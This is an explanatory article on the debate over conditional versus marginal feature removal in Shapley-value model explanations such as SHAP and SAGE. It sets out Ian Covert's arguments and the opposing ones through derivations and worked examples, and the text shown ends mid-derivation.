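# Ian Covert on conditional and marginal feature removal in model explanations

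## Two ways to remove a feature from a model

Feature removal is a technique for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. A model takes inputs called features, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of a disease. To find out how much one feature matters, a researcher can withhold it and see how much the prediction changes. Many explanation methods work this way, and most need a replacement for the withheld value. Since about 2019, researchers have disagreed over how to choose the replacement. Some draw it from the values the feature tends to take given the remaining features, while others draw it from the feature's overall distribution and ignore the remaining features.

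Ian Covert, who completed a doctorate under Su-In Lee at the University of Washington with the thesis *Transparent Machine Learning* (2023), has argued for taking the remaining features into account when removing a feature. Covert makes this argument in two papers with Lee and Scott Lundberg, then at Microsoft Research. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (NeurIPS, 2020) introduced SAGE, which credits each feature with a share of a model's overall accuracy. *Explaining by Removing* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2021) brought 26 existing methods under one description and named them removal-based explanations.

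On their account, three choices define any method of this kind: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines (a single prediction, or the error over a whole dataset), and how it summarises the results in a readable form. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. The disagreement is about how to remove features.

### Why a model cannot simply skip an input

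A trained model is a function with a fixed number of inputs. For example, a model that computes three times height plus twice weight has no output if the weight is missing. Some models accept missing values, but most do not.

Replacing a removed feature with zero lets the model compute a prediction, but zero is rarely a neutral value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction about a man. If the data code male as 0, replacing gender with zero changes nothing, so gender gets no credit. If the data code male as 1, and the model's coefficients change to match, gender gets a credit of −10, even though the man and the predictions are the same. Using the average instead of zero solves this problem for a linear model, because gender then gets the same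 credit under either coding. The average is less appealing for other kinds of model, since it describes someone half male and half female, which matches no record in the data.

A researcher could instead train a separate model for every subset of the features. With $d$ features, that means $2^d$ models, and the predictions for the smaller subsets would come from models other than the one being explained.

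In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues set three conditions for a proper substitute. It must give a prediction for any subset $S$ of the features, not depend on the values outside $S$, and agree with the original model $f$ when $S$ contains every feature. Some methods for images fail the second condition because they "remove" pixels by blurring them, and a blurred picture still carries information about the original pixels. The SAGE paper calls the substitute a restricted model, written here as $F(x_S)$, where $x_S$ stands for the values of the features in $S$.

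Both sides of the dispute build the restricted model by averaging. They replace the removed features with many different values, run the original model on each completed input, and take the mean of the outputs. They disagree about which distribution to draw the values from.

**Conditional removal** draws the missing values from their distribution given the features that remain:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

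**Marginal removal** draws them without regard to the features that remain. With $X_{\bar S}$ for the features outside $S$,

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and a researcher withholds the weight of someone 195 centimetres tall. Conditional removal averages the model's output over the weights of people of that height. Marginal removal averages it over everyone's weight, so many of the inputs describe a very tall person with a short person's weight.

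Marginal removal is easy to carry out. In *Shapley values*, a lecture from their course on explainable AI, Covert and Lee (2022) explain that it involves picking some rows from the dataset, substituting their values for the missing features, running the model and averaging the outputs. If several features are missing, their replacements come from the same row, so the missing features keep their relations to one another and lose only their relation to the remaining features. Conditional removal has no comparable method, because a dataset seldom has enough rows that match the person in question on every remaining feature. Estimating the conditional distribution usually requires another model.

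If the missing features are statistically independent of the remaining ones, conditioning makes no difference and the two formulas give the same number.

### The Shapley value

A restricted model yields one prediction for every subset of features, so twenty features give more than a million predictions. Most of the work in this dispute reduces these to one number per feature using the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game.

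Covert and Lee explain it with a company. Each group of employees $S$ that turns up for work earns some profit $v(S)$, and the question is how much of the total each employee deserves. What an employee adds depends on who is already there. Shapley's answer is to let the employees arrive one at a time, note how much the profit rises when employee $i$ comes in, and average that rise over every possible order of arrival. As a formula, with $D$ for the full set of $d$ players,

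$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With two players there are two orders, each with a weight of one half.

The rule is well regarded because it is provably the only one with all four of these properties: the credits add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$; interchangeable players get equal credit; a player who never adds anything gets zero; and the credits for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the individual games' credits.

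SHAP, the best-known method of this type, explains a prediction by treating the features as the players and the restricted model's output as the profit, $v(S) = F(x_S)$. SAGE divides the profit with the same formula, but defines it as how much the features in $S$ reduce the model's average error. In both cases, the theorem determines how to divide the profit once $v$ is chosen, but not how to remove a feature. Two researchers who remove features differently can therefore both compute valid Shapley values for the same prediction and get different answers.

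### One prediction, two sets of credits

A model with two inputs can illustrate the difference. It returns the first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on the output. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$, for which the model returns 1.

There are four subsets, and the restricted model takes these values:

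| Features kept | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.8 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With neither feature kept, the output is the average of $x_1$ over the population, which is 0. With $x_1$ kept, the output is 1, whatever value replaces $x_2$. The two methods differ when only $x_2$ is kept. Conditional removal gives the average of $x_1$ given $x_2$. For two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$, that average is $\rho x_2$, which is 0.8 here. Marginal removal ignores $x_2$ and gives the population average of 0.

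Putting the conditional column into the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.4$$

and the marginal column gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0)\big] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0$$

Both pairs add up to 1, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Under conditional removal, $x_2$'s 0.4 comes entirely from the ordering in which $x_2$ is added first. If we know only that $x_2$ is 1, we expect $x_1$ to be about 0.8, so learning $x_1$ afterwards adds only 0.2.

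For any correlation $\rho$, the conditional credits at this input are $1 - \rho/2$ and $\rho/2$. When $\rho$ is 0, both methods credit the features with 1 and 0. When $\rho$ is 1, the features are copies of each other and conditional removal splits the credit evenly. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, described a version of this last case with the same model and two binary features that are always equal. At the input $(1, 1)$, the prediction is one half above average. Conditional removal credits each feature with a quarter, while marginal removal credits $x_1$ with the whole half.

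The same pattern appears in models that use all their inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) considers $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$, with standard normal features. When the features are independent, both methods give credits of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8, the marginal credits do not change, because in a linear model a feature's marginal credit is its coefficient times its value minus its mean. The conditional credits become 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

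### SHAP's definition and SHAP's estimator

The dispute goes back to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. In it, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, which is conditional removal. To compute these values, they replaced the distribution of the missing features given the present ones with the marginal distribution of the missing features, and labelled the step "assume feature independence". Their estimator KernelSHAP, which works on any model by fitting a weighted linear regression, relied on that step.

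Lundberg and Lee offered the independence assumption to simplify a hard calculation. It introduces no error when features are independent, but real features seldom are. A user who applied the definition to the two-feature model would expect 0.6 and 0.4, but KernelSHAP, which samples from the marginal distribution by default, would return 1 and 0. More data would not remove the difference, because the estimator converges to a different quantity. SAGE has the same mismatch, since its definition uses conditional removal but its sampling algorithm, in practice, uses marginal removal. In the supplementary materials to the SAGE paper (2020), Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this yields the Shapley values of a different game.

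Some researchers treated the marginal distribution as a stopgap and looked for better estimates of the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues, at Amazon, held that the marginal distribution was the right choice and that SHAP's definition was wrong to use the conditional one. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP by bringing the software closer to its definition.

The argument also produced confusing terms. Janzing and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the study of causation, between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Conditional removal corresponds to observing and marginal removal to setting, so many papers, including Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper, call the two versions *observational* and *interventional*. "Interventional" is easily misread as meaning a change to the person the data describes, when only the model's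 input changes. Chen and colleagues preferred "marginal" in their 2022 survey to avoid this ambiguity.

A second pair of names comes from Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. Conditional removal is called *on-manifold* because it stays inside this region, and marginal removal is called *off-manifold* because it can leave it. Recent papers mostly use the terms "conditional" and "marginal". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, keep "interventional" as a second name for the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and does not cover the marginal one.

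The main complaint about conditional removal is that it gives credit to features the model doesn't use, as it gave 0.4 to $x_2$ above. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) turned this objection into a formal requirement, which they call Dummy, that a feature whose value never changes the model's output must get zero credit. Shapley's zero-credit property doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to the game $v$, and an unused feature can change $v$ without changing $f$.

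Marginal removal is criticized for running the model on off-manifold inputs, such as Covert and Lee's example of a record that combines "male" with "housewife". In the two-feature model, removing $x_1$ while keeping $x_2 = 1$ means drawing $x_1$ from the whole population, and about 2 percent of those draws fall below −2. Among real cases with $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is more than four and a half standard deviations below the mean. A model that just returns $x_1$ behaves the same there as anywhere else, but a neural network fitted to real data was trained on almost no examples from that region, so its output there could be almost anything.

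## Covert's argument for the conditional distribution

Covert, Lundberg and Lee first defended conditional removal in 2020, while defining SAGE. Let $Y$ be the true label and $\ell$ a loss function, which scores how wrong a prediction is. SAGE applies the Shapley value to the predictive power of each set of features, the amount by which they reduce the average loss compared with giving everyone the model's average prediction:

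$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathbb{E}[f(X)], Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(X_S), Y)\big]$$

The data, the model and the loss function determine everything in the formula except the restricted model $F$. In the supplement to the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues give three reasons for defining $F$ by conditional removal: it stays as close as possible to the original model, it connects SAGE to the information in the data, and it avoids off-manifold inputs. *Explaining by Removing* added an argument from the laws of probability a year later.

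### The closest model that uses fewer features

Suppose we have to replace $f$, which uses every feature, with some function $g$ that uses only the features in $S$. For a numerical output, a natural measure of how far $g$ departs from $f$ is the squared difference, averaged over the data. Write $m(X_S)$ for the conditional restricted model, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]$. Splitting $f - g$ into $(f - m) + (m - g)$ and squaring gives

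$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - m)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m - g)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f - m)(m - g)\big]$$

The last term is zero because, at any fixed value of $X_S$, $m - g$ is constant and $f - m$ averages to zero. The average is zero because $m$ is the mean of $f$ at that value. The first term doesn't depend on $g$, so only the second is left to minimise. It is zero when $g$ equals $m$, so no other function of $X_S$ is closer to $f$ on average.

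The earlier two-feature model returns $x_1$. When only $x_2$ is kept, the conditional answer of $0.8x_2$ has a mean squared distance of 0.36 from $f$, while the marginal answer of 0 has a distance of 1. The marginal answer's extra 0.64 comes from ignoring what $x_2$ indicates about $x_1$.

For classifiers, which output a probability for each class, Covert and colleagues measure the distance with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The average divergence again splits into a part that doesn't depend on $g$ and a part that is zero when $g$ is the conditional average of $f$.

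Both results are cases of a more general one. *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020) states the same two-term split for every Bregman divergence, a family of loss functions that includes squared error and KL divergence. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) proves that, under mild conditions, the mean is the best guess for every random variable only if the loss belongs to this family. Absolute error is outside the family, and conditional removal does not always minimize it. Suppose that among people with a given $x_S$, the model returns 1 for 30 percent and 0 for the rest. Conditional removal returns 0.3, with an average absolute error of 0.42, while returning 0 would reduce the error to 0.30.

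One reviewer of the SAGE paper by Covert and colleagues asked what would follow from using a conditional quantile instead of the mean. This change would not support marginal removal, because the best guess under absolute error is the conditional median, which still depends on the conditional distribution.

Closeness matters in SAGE because a poor substitute inflates the error attributed to losing a feature. Suppose $Y$ is $x_1$ plus independent noise. Removing $x_1$ from the model above raises the mean squared error by 0.36 under conditional removal and by 1 under marginal removal. The marginal figure is larger because it also includes the error from not using $x_2$. Covert and colleagues therefore call the closest model the conservative choice.

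The derivation doesn't use the label $Y$, so the result is about $f$ alone and would hold even for a badly trained model or an arbitrary formula. Conditional removal best approximates the model's outputs on real inputs, which is surely one way of being faithful to the model, though people often describe it as faithful to the data rather than to the model.

Covert's conclusion depends on averaging over real inputs. If we average instead over artificial inputs that combine one person's kept features with another person's removed features, the same algebra favours marginal removal, because the mean of $f$ given $x_S$ on those inputs is the marginal formula. In the example, the marginal answer of 0 is still at a distance of 1 from $f$, but the conditional answer of $0.8x_2$ is now at a distance of 1.64. Someone who cares how the model behaves on such inputs can accept every step of Covert's derivation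 and still prefer marginal removal.

### What SAGE measures when the model is optimal

Under squared error, the best possible model predicts the mean of $Y$ given all the features. Averaging that model over the conditional distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] \mid X_S\big] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$$

which is the best possible prediction from the features in $S$. The same holds for the Bayes classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class. Conditional removal therefore turns an optimal model into an optimal model for fewer features, and Covert and colleagues state that no other convention does this. One model can then stand in for the $2^d$ models that a researcher would otherwise have to train.

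In classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. For an optimal predictor that uses $X_S$, the average of this loss is $H(Y \mid X_S)$, the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains about $Y$ once we know $X_S$. Predictive power becomes

$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues put this into the Shapley formula and get

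$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\; I(Y; X_i \mid X_S)$$

A feature's SAGE value is then the information it adds about the label, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added, and it can't be negative. If $Y$ is the result of a fair coin toss and two features both record it, each feature alone supplies one bit of information and so does the pair, so each feature has a SAGE value of half a bit.

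With squared error, $v(S)$ is the variance in $Y$ that the features in $S$ explain. When $Y$ is $x_1$ plus noise, $x_1$ alone explains 1, $x_2$ alone explains 0.64, and both together explain 1. The SAGE values are 0.68 and 0.32. Under marginal removal they would be 1 and 0, because the restricted model would return 0 given only $x_2$, even though $0.8x_2$ is a better prediction.

This connection makes conditional SAGE useful to people who use a model only to learn about a population. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats conditional SAGE values as population quantities and provides confidence intervals for them. Existing software could estimate these values but did not provide intervals with established coverage.

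The argument's weak point is its assumption that the model is optimal, since real models only approximate the Bayes classifier or the conditional mean. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) gives the example of a model that returns $x_1$ even though $x_1$ is independent of the label and of every other feature, and the best prediction is always 0. If $x_1$ has a variance of 1, its SAGE value under squared error is −1 rather than zero, because using it makes the predictions worse. This value correctly describes the model, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of how much information $x_1$ carries about the label. Conditional removal doesn't help, because it is the same as marginal removal when the features are independent.

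*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) formalizes this weakness in a theorem, which shows that the error in SAGE estimates comes mainly from excess risk, the gap between a model's average loss and the lowest achievable loss. For SAGE, these gaps add up over all subsets of features. A researcher who uses SAGE to study the data should therefore worry about model quality at least as much as about the removal method.

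Although the formula in terms of mutual information requires conditional removal, marginal removal can also reveal something about the data. When $Y$ is $x_1$ plus noise, an optimal model ignores $x_2$, so marginal removal gives $x_2$ a value of zero. This reflects the fact that $x_2$ adds nothing once we know $x_1$. Conditional removal gives $x_2$ alone a predictive power of 0.64, which reflects its association with $Y$ when we know nothing else. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) concludes that the two versions of SAGE address different questions and that comparing their values directly is not meaningful.

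### Inputs that never occur

The third reason is that marginal removal, unlike conditional removal, can produce off-manifold inputs. In their lecture, Covert and Lee say the problem is that the model's behaviour on such inputs is undefined.

The clearest case is the one that Covert and colleagues mention, in which two features are perfectly correlated and one is missing. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and consider the models

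$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

for different values of $c$. The bracket is zero for every real input, so all these models make the same predictions and no test on real data could distinguish them. At the input $(1, 1)$, with both features averaging 0, conditional removal gives each feature one half, whatever $c$ is. Marginal removal gives $1 + c$ and $-c$. If $c$ is 100, the credits are 101 and −100. They describe the formula accurately, but the training data did nothing to determine $c$.

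Replacing each missing feature independently is worse still, because it breaks the relations among the missing features as well as their relation to the features that remain. Quantitative Input Influence (QII), an earlier method that also uses Shapley values, replaces features this way.

This objection is a reason to reject marginal removal, but it doesn't show that conditional removal is correct. For example, a method could draw with equal probability from all the values that occur alongside $x_S$, however common or rare they are. It would stay on the manifold but give different answers from Covert's. The objection is also weaker when the features are nearly independent. Covert and colleagues nevertheless encourage work that would make their own marginal sampling unnecessary.

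### The argument from the laws of probability

*Explaining by Removing* starts from the meaning of a model's output. A classifier usually estimates the probability of a label given all the features, and a regression model estimates the label's expected value. Covert and colleagues propose reading the restricted model the same way, as an estimate given only some of the features. The estimates for different subsets must then be consistent with one another.

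Suppose a model predicts a disease from sex and chest pain. Among patients with chest pain, it gives women a probability of 20 percent and men 60 percent, and three quarters of these patients are men. The estimate for a patient with chest pain whose sex we don't know has to be $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.6$, or 50 percent. If men make up half of all patients, marginal removal gives 40 percent, which is too low for patients with chest pain.

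Covert and colleagues call a restricted model *consistent* with a distribution $q(X)$ if its estimates obey two laws. The first is countable additivity, by which the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The second, which they call Bayes rule, is $P(A \mid B) = P(A, B)/P(B)$. $q(X)$ may differ from the true distribution of the data, $p(X)$.

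Proposition 6 in the paper concerns classifiers. For a given model $f$ and distribution $q$, it states that exactly one restricted model agrees with $f$ on complete inputs and is consistent with $q$. The proof takes three steps:

$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y, x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\, q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$$

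The first equality follows from additivity and the second from Bayes' rule. The third holds because $f$ gives the estimate when all the features are present. The result is conditional removal, with $q$ in place of $p$. The proof also confirms that removing features in two stages gives the same answer as removing them all at once. Proposition 7 gives the same result for regression models.

When features are dependent, marginal removal can be inconsistent with every distribution. For example, suppose $f = x_1 x_2$ and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. With no features kept, marginal removal returns the average of the product, which is 0.8. With $x_1$ kept, it returns 0 for every value of $x_1$, because it multiplies $x_1$ by the average of $x_2$, which is 0. Consistency would require these values to average to 0.8 under some distribution of $x_1$, which is impossible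 because they are all 0.

Covert and colleagues then extend the mutual-information result from SAGE to other removal-based explanations. The table shows how they interpret these explanations for classifiers with cross-entropy loss, omitting additive constants.

| What the method examines | What it measures under conditional removal | Optimal model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Probability of the class given the features kept | Yes |
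| Loss on one labelled example | How much less surprising the features make the label | Yes |
| Expected loss for one input | KL divergence between the label's distribution given all features and given those kept (with a minus sign) | Yes |
| Loss over the dataset, as in SAGE | Mutual information between the features and the label | Yes |
| Difference from the full prediction for one input | KL divergence between the full and restricted predictions (with a minus sign) | No |
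| Difference from the full prediction over the dataset | Mutual information between the features and a label drawn from the model's own probabilities | No |

The last two rows hold for any classifier because they compare the model with itself. Like the closest-model result, they give conditional removal a meaning that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. The regression versions are weaker because most of them reduce to squared distances and explained variances, which say something about information only under further assumptions, such as normal distributions.

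Covert and colleagues also look for support in psychology. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who imagine how a bad outcome could have gone differently tend to replace a surprising part of the story with a more ordinary one, a tendency they named the downhill rule. Conditional removal is similar because it weights alternative values of the removed features by how plausible they are given the remaining ones. The resemblance is suggestive at most, since the rule describes how people revise stories, and it doesn't follow that a numerical explanation should average in the same way. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that their review of the psychology is far from comprehensive.

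### How much the choice of distribution decides

Propositions 6 and 7 give one way to remove features for each $q$, so the laws of probability alone aren't enough to single out conditional removal under the true distribution. QII is consistent with a $q$ in which every feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. Drawing missing values uniformly is consistent with a uniform $q$. Covert and colleagues also count replacement by a fixed baseline, such as zero, as consistent with a $q$ that puts all its probability on the baseline. This last case is degenerate, because conditioning on any other value means dividing by zero, and it works only if we assume that the features are independent. Marginal removal, as Chen and colleagues note, is equivalent to averaging the results for many fixed baselines drawn from the data. Each baseline has its own $q$, and in general no single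 $q$ fits the average.

Covert and colleagues set out these alternatives and then describe consistency with the true distribution $p(X)$ as the natural choice. Their argument depends mostly on that step. Their closing discussion makes the stronger claim that conditional removal is the only approach whose predictions satisfy the standard axioms of probability. This is true if we choose $p(X)$, but QII's predictions satisfy the same axioms under a different distribution.

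Someone who wants to learn about real cases has good reason to choose $p(X)$. Combining a model's estimates with $p(X)$ gives an estimate of how common the label is among real people who share the features in $S$. A different distribution $q$ gives the frequency in an imaginary population, perhaps one where tall people are no heavier than short people. The closest-model result and the preservation of optimality also support choosing $p(X)$, since both refer to the true distribution. Someone who only wants to know how the model turns inputs into outputs has less reason to prefer $p(X)$, or to think of a population at all.

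The propositions also require the output to be a probability or an expected value, but many explanations use log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 50 percent for one kind of patient and 99 percent for another, and the two kinds are equally common. The probability for a patient of unknown kind is the average, 74.5 percent, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives about 91 percent. To stay consistent, a method has to average the probabilities first and then take the log-odds. The closest-model result applies to any numerical output, so it seems the more robust of the two arguments.

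A different set of axioms can also favour a different method. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets requirements on how an explanation should reflect the model as a mathematical function, and finds that conditional Shapley values violate Functional Symmetry, Functional Dummy and Functional Anonymity. Marginal Shapley values satisfy a related requirement, Functional Null, and also Functional Anonymity when all the features have the same distribution. A model can be treated either as a set of predictions about a label, which Covert's axioms constrain, or as a function, whose description the 2024 paper's axioms constrain.

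## The case for the marginal distribution, and what Covert concedes

If a model is a function, it seems reasonable to give no credit to an input that never affects the output. Sundararajan and Najmi call this requirement Dummy and show that conditional removal violates it. In their example, the model returns $y^2$ and never uses $x$. In almost all records $x$ is 1 and $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, but in one very rare record both are 5. The model returns 25 for that record, against an average of about 2.5. Knowing either value is enough to identify the record, so conditional removal splits the difference evenly and gives each feature 11.25.

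They think this could mislead fairness audits. If a lender keeps applicants' sex out of a credit model, a conditional explanation may still give sex a lot of credit, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model uses it. They found the same pattern in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but conditional removal gave credit to the other seven as well. The diabetes result is weaker evidence than the small example, because they estimated the conditional distribution by averaging over patients with exactly the same values. For a patient who shares no values with any other, that estimate gives all ten features equal credit, whatever the model does.

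Conditional credit can also move in the opposite direction from the output. This happens with the model $100x + y$ when the data consist of three equally common records $(x, y)$: $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If $x$ is 1, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional credit for $y$ falls from about 16 to about −8. The credit falls because $y = 0$ occurs only when $x$ is 1, so learning that $y$ is 0 greatly raises the expected output.

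They also object that the conditional credits for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the credits for each, but this is less convincing. Their example explains $y^2$ with $y$ as the only feature, then explains $y^2 + x$ with both features. If both features are included in every explanation, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to its credit of 13.25 in $y^2 + x$.

Marginal removal always satisfies the Dummy axiom, since replacing a feature the model doesn't use leaves its output unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves prefer replacing missing features with values from a single chosen baseline. When no baseline stands out, they recommend averaging over many, which is marginal removal. A chosen baseline can be useful to someone refused a loan. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant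 could change.

The weight the Dummy axiom deserves depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe only the model. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker requirement, under which a feature must get zero credit only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data depends on it.

### Intervening on the model's inputs

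Janzing and colleagues reach marginal removal from the difference between observing a variable and setting it, which they express with Judea Pearl's do-operator. Suppose a hidden factor influences $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, which together determine $Y$. Observing $X_1$ tells us something about the hidden factor, and so about $X_2$ and $X_3$. Setting $X_1$ by hand to a value $a$ tells us nothing about them. If the variables take discrete values, the expected result is therefore

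$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = a)] = \sum_{b,\,c} P(X_2 = b, X_3 = c)\; \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1 = a, X_2 = b, X_3 = c]$$

The intervention cuts the link between $X_1$ and the other two variables but leaves their relation to each other intact, so the probability in this formula is not conditional on $X_1 = a$.

To apply this to a model, Janzing and colleagues separate a person's true features from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. The two normally match, but we could type in a different weight without changing the person. Each input comes from the corresponding true feature and has no effect on the other inputs. Setting the inputs in $S$ therefore leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged, and

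$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

which is marginal removal. The derivation needs no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, only that the inputs cause the output.

Their experiments add little to this argument because they treated the marginal credit, which is known for linear models, as the correct answer. They compared both kinds of credit with that answer, using simulated data and 10,299 records of smartphone motion, and marginal removal came closer.

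The intervention acts on the model, so its result doesn't predict what would happen if the feature changed in the world. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a disease from weight and blood pressure. Marginal removal of weight shows how the estimate changes when we enter other values for weight and leave blood pressure alone. A patient who actually loses weight will probably have lower blood pressure too, so the model's estimate may fall further. The patient's true risk may change by some other amount, since the model may use weight only because it is correlated with a cause of the disease. Covert and colleagues make the same distinction in *Explaining by Removing* and warn that causes in the world are hard to identify from observational data.

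Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the do-operator to the true features instead. Their restricted model averages the output after we set some features in the world and let the effects spread to the others. The credits then depend on why the features are correlated. For the earlier model that returns $x_1$, with a correlation of 0.8 and the input $(1, 1)$, their method gives:

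| Reason for the correlation | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 1 | 0 |

In all three cases, conditional removal gives 0.6 and 0.4, while marginal removal gives 1 and 0. So neither method reliably shows the effect of a change in the world, though each is sometimes right.

Heskes and colleagues object that marginal removal misses indirect effects. In their example, season affects temperature, temperature affects bicycle rentals, and a model predicts rentals from temperature alone. Marginal removal gives the same explanation for a winter day and an autumn day at 13 degrees, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Their method can distinguish the two days, but it requires at least partial knowledge of what causes what. Like marginal removal, it explains the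 model's predictions, which may be wrong about actual rentals.

### Redundant features

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two methods a catch-22. Marginal removal runs the model on off-manifold inputs, while conditional removal requires modeling how all the features are related, and its results also depend on which features the analyst includes.

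The two-feature model can show this last problem. Conditional removal gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ credits of 0.6 and 0.4. Now add a third feature that is an exact copy of $x_2$. The model still returns $x_1$, but $x_1$ comes before both copies in only a third of the possible orders. Its credit becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1 - 0.8) \approx 0.47$$

and the copies get about 0.27 each. Two features that the model never uses now have more than half the credit between them. With more copies, the credit for $x_1$ falls towards 0.2. Marginal removal gives $x_1$ the full credit of 1 however many copies there are.

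Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore get different results, depending on whether the auditors list a sensitive feature alone or with another feature that always matches it. They advise against using Shapley values to explain models except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. That seems too pessimistic for models with nearly independent features, where the two removal methods almost agree and both problems are small.

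### "True to the model" and "true to the data"

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (June 2020), Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee disagree with Kumar and colleagues that the choice exposes a fatal flaw. Covert is not a coauthor. The four argue that marginal removal suits people who want to understand a particular model, and conditional removal suits people who want to learn about the data. They support this with three tests on linear models, using a new algorithm for conditional credits that assumes normally distributed features.

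The first test used health survey data on 25,535 people. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Marginal removal gave BMI no credit. When they listed BMI as a fifth feature, conditional removal gave it some credit, and the other features received less. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect bias, because a model may depend on a sensitive feature indirectly, through features correlated with it. They note that a simpler analysis of correlations could find such features.

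In the second test, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether applicants would default. They ranked each applicant's features by the credit each method assigned them, replaced as many as ten with the population mean, one at a time, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one.

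This result follows from how they designed the test. In a logistic regression, the log-odds are a linear function of the features. With coefficient $\beta_i$ and mean $\mu_i$, setting feature $i$ to its mean lowers the log-odds by

$$\beta_i x_i - \beta_i \mu_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

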